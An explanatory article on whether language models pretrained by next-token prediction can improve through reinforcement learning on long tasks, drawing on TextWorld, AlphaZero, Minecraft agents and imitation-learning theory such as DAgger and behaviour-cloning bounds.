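# Can Language Models Trained by Supervised Learning Bootstrap Through Complex Environments?

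## What does it mean to bootstrap?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Most of its knowledge comes from supervised learning, in which a training program adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the network predicts a fixed collection of examples well. In reinforcement learning, the learner instead acts and receives a score for the outcome, and the training program makes high-scoring actions more likely.

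A model bootstraps from experience when it acts, trains on the record of its own actions, and repeats this over many rounds, acting a little better each time. Researchers disagree about whether a model first trained to predict text can improve this way on long tasks and in environments it has never seen. They disagree partly because they use "bootstrap" to mean several different things.

### One small game

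TextWorld is a program that generates text adventures. The player reads a description, types a command and reads what happens. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) trained small language models on TextWorld games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest. In such a game, the player might have to take a key, unlock a door, go south and pick up a lamp.

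The state is the full situation inside the game, including where the player stands, what each room holds and whether the door is locked. A language model never receives the full state, only the transcript so far, and a lamp behind the door doesn't appear there until someone opens it. An action is a command such as "take key". The model writes the command token by token, so in the mathematics of training each token is an action too, although the game responds only once the command is complete. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is already a policy, since it gives a probability to each possible continuation of the transcript.

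In many text games, the environment gives the model a list of permitted commands to choose from, as *EnvRL* (2026) describes. Wang and Ammanabrolu withheld the list, so their models had to come up with commands that the game would accept.

The reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. The imagined game could return 1 for the lamp and 0 for everything else. A designer can also reward intermediate progress. *AgentOdyssey* (2026), which generates much longer text games, gives rewards for quest milestones, new areas, crafted objects and defeated enemies.

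A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, from the opening description to the win or the cut-off. Its horizon is the number of decisions in it, which here is at least four commands for a win, and more if the player wanders. When Wang and Ammanabrolu set the cut-off at six commands, reinforcement learning raised the win rate of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 5% to 55%. With a cut-off of sixteen, the win rate rose from 17% to 88%.

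### Two objectives

Supervised learning on text minimises the next-token loss. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, and $D$ for the collection of training texts:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

For each text $x$, the sum runs over its tokens, and each term depends on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that $D$ contains an expert's winning transcript of the key-and-lamp game and, for simplicity, that each command is one token. If the model gives "take key" a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

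Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward instead:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less.

The important difference between the two objectives is the distribution under each $\mathbb{E}$. In the next-token loss, the examples come from $D$, which doesn't change with the weights and already contains the right answer at every position. In the reinforcement learning objective, the examples come from $\pi_\theta$, the policy being trained, so changing the weights also changes the data.

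If the model gives each of the four correct commands a probability of 0.5, it wins without a mistake in about 6 of 100 attempts. Training on those rollouts might raise each probability to 0.6, which would produce about 13 such wins in the next hundred attempts. At 0.8, there would be about 41. Each improvement in play thus provides better data for the next round of training. But if each probability starts at 0.05, the model wins without a mistake only about six times in a million attempts. Nearly every batch then contains only scores of zero, so the training program has nothing to reinforce.

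In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto say that supervised learning alone is "not adequate for learning from interaction." They argue that it would need correct examples covering every situation in which the learner must act, and nobody has these for unfamiliar situations.

Next-token training and reinforcement learning are nevertheless closer in form than their formulas suggest. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gets from the first to the second in a single step, by sampling texts from the model and multiplying each text's next-token loss by its reward. This is the core of REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a failure, it amounts to next-token training on the winning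 rollouts. In practice, REINFORCE also subtracts a baseline from the reward, roughly the model's expected reward. If the model wins 6% of the time, a win then has a weight of 0.94 and a failure a weight of −0.06. Unlike the plain next-token loss, REINFORCE with a baseline therefore also pushes probability away from the text in failed attempts.

### Two meanings of bootstrapping

Bootstrapping from experience means repeatedly training a model on data that its own current policy produced, as in the loop in the arithmetic above. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that began with random moves and improved by playing itself, is a familiar example. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement in nearly the same way. The loop must run without continuing human annotation or correction, and each round must build on the results of the previous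 one. The definition allows outside help, such as a teacher model or a verifier, meaning anything that judges whether an attempt is right or wrong.

The image of someone lifting himself by his own bootstraps is slightly misleading, because the model gets information from outside itself. In the game, that information includes the fact that a locked door won't open, and the final reward.

The other meaning belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning. A value function gives, for each state, the total reward that a policy can expect from there on. One way to estimate it is to play to the end many times and average the results. Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. After a single step it moves the estimate for the old state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the new state:

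$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big]$$

Suppose the estimated future reward is 0.2 at the start of a game and 0.4 once the player has the key. The player takes the key and receives no reward. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5 and no discounting, the estimate for the start rises to 0.3, although the player has not finished the game. Sutton and Barto call this bootstrapping in *Temporal-Difference Learning* because the update is based partly on an existing estimate. "Value bootstrapping" is a clearer name.

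Bootstrapping value estimates and bootstrapping from experience can each happen without the other. Temporal-difference learning can estimate the value of a fixed policy without improving it. REINFORCE can improve a policy repeatedly from final rewards alone, with no value estimates. Many systems combine the two by training a second network, the critic, to estimate values while the policy learns. The dispute over language models is mainly about bootstrapping from experience, and value estimates are one tool for doing that.

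### How a language model is made

Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining applies the next-token loss to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Patel notes that a base model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because its training data contain lists of questions.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same loss on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of prompts with good responses. When the responses are an expert's recorded actions, such as winning transcripts of the text game, researchers call the method behaviour cloning.

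The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and code uses verifiable rewards (RLVR), which come from automatically checking whether the final answer matches the known answer or the program passes its tests.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) carried out pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning on a small scale. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens. For SFT, they used mathematics problems, each with a written solution. For reinforcement learning, they kept the problems but discarded the solutions, so the model had to write all the reasoning itself. It received a reward of 1 or 0 for whether its final answer was correct.

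Leading laboratories now use all of these stages, so results from current frontier models don't show what prediction alone can do. Even a model called a "base model" may have had further training. Wang and Ammanabrolu's "base model" is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the 17% in the text game is not the score of a model trained only to predict text.

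### Measuring what a model can reach

A model that wins more often after training may have learned something, or it may have become more consistent at what it did occasionally before. To separate these, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ sampled attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

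and the score for a set of problems is the average. Take a set of just two. Before training, the model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Here are two ways in which training could turn out:

| | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| After sharpening | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After expansion | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

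Sharpening raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$, while expansion raises both. In the table, the trained model has a higher pass@1 than the old one but a lower pass@64, because it almost never solves problem B. The values for B come from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), which calculates that the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 0.92 to 0.025.

What a model can "reach" always depends on how many attempts it gets. The final layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every winning sequence also has some probability, however tiny. Given unlimited samples and a sampler that does not cut off unlikely tokens, even an untrained network would eventually solve problem B. With a limited number of attempts, what a model can solve depends on coverage, the amount of probability that the starting model gives to good responses.

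Bansal and colleagues got both outcomes on grade-school mathematics, starting from the same pretrained checkpoints. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When they ran SFT first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This is one small model on one kind of problem, but it shows that whether reinforcement learning sharpens a model can depend on the training that came before it.

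### Three questions under one name

A model with fixed weights may still be able to improve by acting. If it plays the text game ten times in a row and every transcript stays in its input, it may try the door, fail, and go for the key first in later games. This is called in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that uses feedback from the world to adapt its action policy, and such a player arguably qualifies. However, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that to keep learning, a frozen imitator would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what a real learning algorithm does by changing weights over millions of steps, which he thinks is impossible in practice.

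Whether supervised updates on the model's own outputs suffice is a separate question. Suppose a model plays a hundred games and wins six. Its developers fine-tune it on those six games with the ordinary next-token loss, then repeat the process. Patel calls this rejection sampling, and points out that the model learns nothing about what went wrong in the 94 discarded games. The loss is purely supervised, but the data come from the model being trained. Developers could run many rounds of this and truthfully say that they had used only supervised learning.

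Finally, Wang and Ammanabrolu's increase in success rate from 17% to 88% shows that reinforcement learning can start from a language model. But a success rate on single attempts can't settle whether it also produces expansion, taking the model further than it could go before.

People easily confuse these questions, but an answer to one often doesn't answer the next. Byrnes, for example, limits his own argument about frozen weights. He says that if a program gathers data and runs weight updates in a loop, the learning comes from that loop and not from imitation. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still expect reinforcement learning to make language models much more capable.

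The sceptical view is that training on prediction largely fixes what a model can do. On this view, notes and transcripts in the input only add text for the same weights to process, and later training mostly shifts probability among outputs the model could already produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL sharpens a model's abilities but does not expand them, based on a small experiment in which pass@1 rose by about two points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633.

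Optimists argue that learning to predict gives a model the initial competence it needs, since trial and error would otherwise never find a reward, and that experience can then add to that competence. A model can write down what it has learned and read it later, and weight updates can turn rare successes into lasting skills. Optimists can point to *AuXSpec* (2026), where a fine-tuned model for writing program specifications solved 85.7% of its test problems within 256 attempts before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterward.

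## Why must a reinforcement learning agent bootstrap, and why does it often fail?

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to games long before they applied it to language models, and that work shows what bootstrapping needs. An agent with no demonstrations to copy can learn only from its own attempts. It gets no data about the later stages of a task until it can reach them, so it has to bootstrap from experience. Bootstrapping can fail to start because no attempt earns a reward, or it can start and then break down because errors in the agent's own estimates feed back into its training.

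### A lock with 20 steps

Suppose an agent must open a lock with two buttons that opens only after 20 correct presses. One wrong press spoils the attempt, and the agent gets no signal until the lock opens. If it presses at random, it succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce.

Now suppose the policy already presses the right button 90% of the time at each step, perhaps because it was trained on demonstrations of opening similar locks. It succeeds in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of attempts. A batch of 100 attempts then contains about a dozen successes, which is enough for reinforcement learning to improve the policy.

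On a lock with 200 steps, the same policy succeeds with probability $0.9^{200}$, which is less than once in a billion attempts and over a thousand times lower than the success rate of random pressing on the short lock. To get back to a success rate of about 12%, the policy would have to be right about 99% of the time at each step. So a good starting policy provides coverage only up to a certain horizon, and keeping the same success rate on a task ten times as long requires a per-step error rate about ten times lower.

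Intermediate signals greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the lock clicked after every correct press, each failed attempt would reveal one more step of the combination. A player who remembered the clicks would open the short lock within 21 attempts and the long one within 201. Designers of training environments often reward milestones for this reason, but they have to know what the milestones are.

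Some real games closely resemble the silent lock. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder before getting the first reward, a golden key. The deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen, explored by occasionally pressing a random button. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames.

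*Go-Explore* (2019) got much further by making the agent remember promising situations, return to them, and explore from there, so it doesn't have to repeat a long run of correct moves by luck. A second phase then trains a policy to imitate the best sequences, as if they were human demonstrations. The algorithm's mean score on Montezuma's Revenge was 43,763, or 666,474 when it was given some knowledge of the game. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

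### The deadly triad

Even an agent that finds rewards can fail to learn from them. When rewards come late, many algorithms rely on value bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto warn that combining it with two other common techniques is dangerous, and call the three the "deadly triad". *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tested how much damage the combination does in practice.

The other two techniques are function approximation and off-policy learning. In function approximation, a single set of weights produces the estimates for all states, so changing the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. In off-policy learning, the agent learns about one policy from data that a different policy collected, such as records of its own earlier games. All three techniques are useful. Function approximation is needed because nobody could store a separate value for every position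 in Go, value bootstrapping lets the agent learn in the middle of an attempt, and off-policy learning gets more use out of data that is hard to collect.

Sutton and Barto show the danger with two states. The approximator has a single weight, $w$, and estimates the value of the first state as $w$ and of the second as $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, with no reward. If there are no later rewards either, the true value of both states is 0, which the approximator could represent exactly by setting $w$ to 0.

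Start instead with $w = 1$, so that the estimates are 1 and 2. The temporal-difference update compares the first estimate with the discounted second one, finds it too low, and raises it. But the only way to raise it is to increase $w$, which raises the second estimate twice as much:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\,\big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, every update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. The weight grows without limit and is above 11,000 after 100 updates. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because for any discount above 0.5, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it.

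Taking away any one of the three ingredients stops the explosion:

- **Without off-policy data**, the agent also has to learn from what happens after the second state. If the game ends there with no reward, that update pulls $2w$ towards 0 and multiplies $w$ by 0.6. A full pass through both states then shrinks $w$ by about a third.
- **Without value bootstrapping**, the target for the first state is the actual final result, 0, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9.
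- **Without function approximation**, each state has its own number. The first estimate rises to 1.98 and stays there. This is wrong, since nothing ever corrects the second estimate, but it is stable.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the problem arises because these methods usually don't minimise any fixed objective. With value bootstrapping, the targets change along with the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy determines the data, the data determine the targets, the targets change the network, and the network changes the policy.

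Basic temporal-difference learning is guaranteed to converge when the data is on-policy and the approximation is linear, meaning each estimate is a weighted sum of features. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks in general, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which even on-policy training diverged.

DQN contains the whole triad and still learned to play many Atari games well. According to *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020), deep networks seem to show "soft divergence" instead of unbounded growth. The same paper describes a less obvious failure, in which an agent visits a state often but never corrects that state's value, because the target depends on another state that the agent doesn't visit.

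DQN also partly remedies this by calculating its targets with a target network, a copy of the value network that stays frozen between occasional refreshes. In the two-state example, freezing the copy at $w = 1$ would keep $w$ from rising above 1.98. But the next refresh would raise that limit to 3.92, so in this worst case freezing alone only delays the explosion. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studies target networks theoretically for linear approximators, partly because they had worked so well in DQN.

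### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The best-known successes of bootstrapping are DeepMind's board-game programs, the first of which began by learning from human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network by behaviour cloning on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's next move, as a language model learns to predict the next token, and was right for 57.0% of the positions in a test set.

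DeepMind's researchers then improved a copy of this network with REINFORCE, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post about the AlphaGo papers, reports that the improved network, without using any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. But when AlphaGo did use search, the original network, trained on human games, guided it better. The researchers guessed that this was because humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So reinforcement learning had produced a stronger player with a narrower range of moves, which looks a lot like sharpening.

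AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without the human games AlphaGo had learned from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

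AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Its weights are random at first, so both outputs start out useless. To choose each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have had few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there.

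Each move's share of the visits then becomes its new probability. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three moves. The search finds that the first move loses a piece two turns later, and it visits the moves 80, 640 and 80 times. The new probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 improve on the policy because the search looked ahead.

The program chooses moves for both players in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

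$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network's estimate $v$ to predict the result. The second trains its move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ to match the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the last keeps the weights small. The second term has the same form as the next-token loss, except that the target comes from a search instead of human text. In the example above, the second term is 1.19 before training and would be 0.64 if the network matched the search probabilities exactly.

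AlphaZero's inner step is therefore supervised learning, and the bootstrapping comes from the loop around it. Training the network to predict the search's output improves the next search, which then gives the network a better target. Each iteration improves the system only by a small amount, according to DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

Self-play also matches the difficulty to the learner's skill. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn as little as someone pressing buttons at random on the 20-step lock. But when two random players play Go, one of them wins, so the rewards carry information from the first game. The opponent then improves as fast as the learner does.

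The loop also avoids the worst of the deadly triad. The value estimate is trained toward the actual result of the game, although other value estimates influence the search, and the data come from recent versions of the network. This probably helps explain the smooth learning, without oscillations, that Silver and colleagues describe for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero also had an extra safeguard, since a new network could start generating games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped that test and still learned.

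AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Its advantage over the older version came from a better network as well as from self-play. Silver and colleagues estimate that two changes to the architecture each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

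They therefore made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted 60.4% of human moves in a test set from the online server, more than the self-play network did. It also played better at first. But the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training, which showed that, past a certain point, playing well was a different skill from predicting human moves.

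A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced these ratings:

| Program | Start of training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | random play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | random play | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost their match 89–11, so self-play eventually made up for any advantage of a human start. The result doesn't prove that human games were a handicap, since Master also relied on hand-written features. The bottom row shows that the finished network is more than 2,000 points weaker without search. Such a large gap means that the network can always learn something from the search.

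AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It lost none of the 100 games in their match. The four-hour figure is a little misleading, because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks. The full nine-hour run, which included 44 million games, would have taken one of those chips about five years.

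DeepMind also gave AlphaZero the exact rules, so each simulated move led to the position that would follow in a real game. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* attributes the improvement to this perfect simulator. Everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules, so more computation is as good as more data, which is not true of most subjects people write about.

### Minecraft with and without human data

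Minecraft is closer to the 200-step lock than Go is. The player starts with nothing in a large, randomly generated world and has no equal opponent to practise against. To get a diamond, the player must collect wood, make a series of tools, mine and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground. A proficient human usually needs more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make the next tool, a diamond pickaxe.

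*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether imitation could make this task learnable. The internet has plenty of videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. The researchers paid people to play while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer the players' actions from video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do, because the model can also look at later frames. The model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy.

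They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. The policy could chop down trees and sometimes make a crafting table, which players need for most later tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

Baker and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning from different starting points. Each episode lasted ten minutes, and the agent received a reward for every item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe:

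| Start of reinforcement learning | Final reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | almost none | never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of online video | about 13 | mined iron ore and made furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
| The same, plus extra imitation of early-game video | 25 | diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

The failure from random weights isn't surprising given the controls. The agents used a mouse and keyboard and chose an action 20 times a second. Chopping a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the player is already facing a tree. Baker and colleagues estimate that a naive random policy has a $1/2^{60}$ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion. An agent starting from random weights therefore has practically no chance of earning the first milestone reward and learning from it.

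The difference between the other two runs is more informative about starting policies. The extra imitation taught the model no new behaviours but made it better at what it could already do. For example, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. Yet with this training, reinforcement learning reached the diamond pickaxe, whereas without it the model had stopped at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues think the policy without the extra imitation was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials. As with the lock, a moderate improvement in the early steps made later rewards common enough to learn from.

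With the extra imitation, the trained agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for human players with the same goal and time limit. The humans got a diamond in 15% of episodes, slightly less often than the agent, but they made a diamond pickaxe in 12%, far more often than the agent did.

Even this agent needed a penalty for moving too far from the imitated policy. When Baker and colleagues ran the training without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. While the agent was learning to collect logs and make planks, it had probably forgotten how to do the later steps, which had not yet earned it any reward.

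A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent that obtained diamonds without any human recordings. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward after each action. A policy network and a critic then train on sequences that the world model generates. These sequences last only about 15 steps, less than a second of play, so the critic has to estimate the value of everything after that. This is value bootstrapping with neural networks and stored data, which is close to the deadly triad, although the current policy chooses the actions in the generated sequences. To keep the critic stable, DreamerV3 also trains it to stay close to the predictions of a copy whose weights are a slowly changing average of the critic's past weights.

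All ten DreamerV3 agents trained in Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while three established algorithms run for comparison never found any. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or about one in 250.

DreamerV3's success does not refute OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning from scratch fails, because the agents faced different tasks. Hafner and colleagues let their agent craft items with a single command instead of dragging them with a mouse. They also changed how blocks break, because a random policy rarely holds a key down long enough to break one, which makes logs nearly impossible to collect with the normal controls. Their episodes lasted 30 minutes instead of ten.

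DreamerV3 also received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. It could hardly have succeeded without these rewards, because it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. DreamerV3 needed no human demonstrations, but humans had to break the task into stages that it could reach.

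DreamerV3 also relies heavily on prediction. Hafner and colleagues switched off different parts of its training signal on 14 tasks and found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on predicting rewards and values. Although the agent gathers its own data by acting, its representation of the world is shaped mostly by a loss computed without rewards.

Its successor, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), returned to learning from recorded play. It obtained diamonds without acting in the real game during training, and did substantially better than OpenAI's imitation-based agent while using 100 times less data. It used the recordings both to copy behaviour and to learn a world model, a simulated Minecraft in which it could practise, so it could bootstrap from imagined experience as far as the model was accurate.

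## How far does imitation alone carry a model through a long task?

In Minecraft, imitating recorded players produced a starting policy that reinforcement learning could improve. Pretraining gives a language model a similar start, because predicting the next token of a human text is a kind of behaviour cloning, with the writer as the expert. But the training data cover only the situations the experts encountered, and a model acting alone soon encounters others.

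### Compounding errors

Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. When it drives on its own, the model drifts a little to the right. The recordings contain few examples of a car near the edge of the road, so the model's next action is more likely to be wrong, and may take the car further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

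Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much it can cost. Let $T$ be the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Suppose the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. The chance of at least one disagreement during an attempt is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\epsilon$. After the first disagreement, the training data guarantee nothing. In the worst case the policy pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in all. Multiplying the two gives a bound on the expected total cost $C$:

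$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the policy leaves the expert's path in at most 10% of attempts and loses at most 100 each time, so its average loss is at most 10. Over 200 steps, the average loss could reach 40.

The worst case can happen. Because $\epsilon$ is an average over all the steps, a policy could have an error rate of 0.001 by failing 10% of the time on the first step and never again on the expert's path. If every such failure ruins the whole attempt, the average loss is exactly 10, compared with about 4.9 when the mistakes are spread evenly over the steps.

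Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, the learner trains on recordings of the expert. In later rounds, the learner performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation, including those the learner reached by mistake, with the action the expert would have taken. A new policy is then trained on these labels and all the earlier data.

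The bound for a policy trained this way depends on a recovery constant, $u$. This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the learner hands control to the expert after some number of steps. Letting the learner act for one step longer raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that it disagrees with the expert at that step. Adding up these increases over all $T$ steps gives

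$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The loss in the example is now at most $0.1u$. If a mistake never adds more than three steps' worth of loss, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. But $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to keep low. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. On the lock from the previous section, even an expert couldn't recover from one wrong press. In such tasks $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the quadratic bound.

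Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. With behaviour cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger with about 1,000 examples each, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings didn't show how to get free.

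Their third test is the closest to a language model. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It identified 82% of characters without this clue and 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter as the clue, as in next-token training. With DAgger it identified 85.5%. The gain is modest, but a wrong letter changes only a small part of the program's next input.

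DAgger needs an expert who can respond to whatever the learner does. Nobody can ask the people who wrote billions of web pages how they would have continued a model's faulty draft.

### Do longer tasks need more demonstrations?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how many demonstrations a learner needs, and get a much more favourable answer. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

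$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the most reward one attempt can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If a win earns 1 and there are a million candidate policies, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to come within 0.1 of the expert's win rate, with 95% confidence. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number is enough whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

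Three assumptions make this possible:

- The learner minimises the log loss, which is the next-token loss applied to actions.
- It uses the same weights at every step, as a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) does. With separate parameters for each step, the number of candidate policies explodes as the horizon grows.
- The policy class contains the expert, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly.

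The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn up to 1, $R$ and the bound both grow with the horizon, though only linearly.

The proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. The learner and the expert go through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner can therefore lose at most $R$ times that chance. The log loss summed over a demonstration's steps is the negative log-probability of the whole action sequence, so minimising it directly limits the chance of ever disagreeing.

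This is consistent with the older result. A 200-step demonstration contains twice as many examples as a 100-step one, so with the same number of demonstrations, the error rate per step can fall from 0.001 to 0.0005. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the attempt then stays at about 10%.

Human text fits the assumptions poorly. Writers don't always continue the same passage in the same way, and for experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues prove only that the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If rewards also accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. No one knows whether a transformer can reproduce human writers exactly, either. If even the best available policy makes some errors, the loss can again depend on the horizon.

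The design of their experiments guaranteed the third assumption. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider, they trained an expert network by reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh network with the same architecture to copy it using only behaviour cloning. They varied the length of the task and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. As the task got longer, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider.

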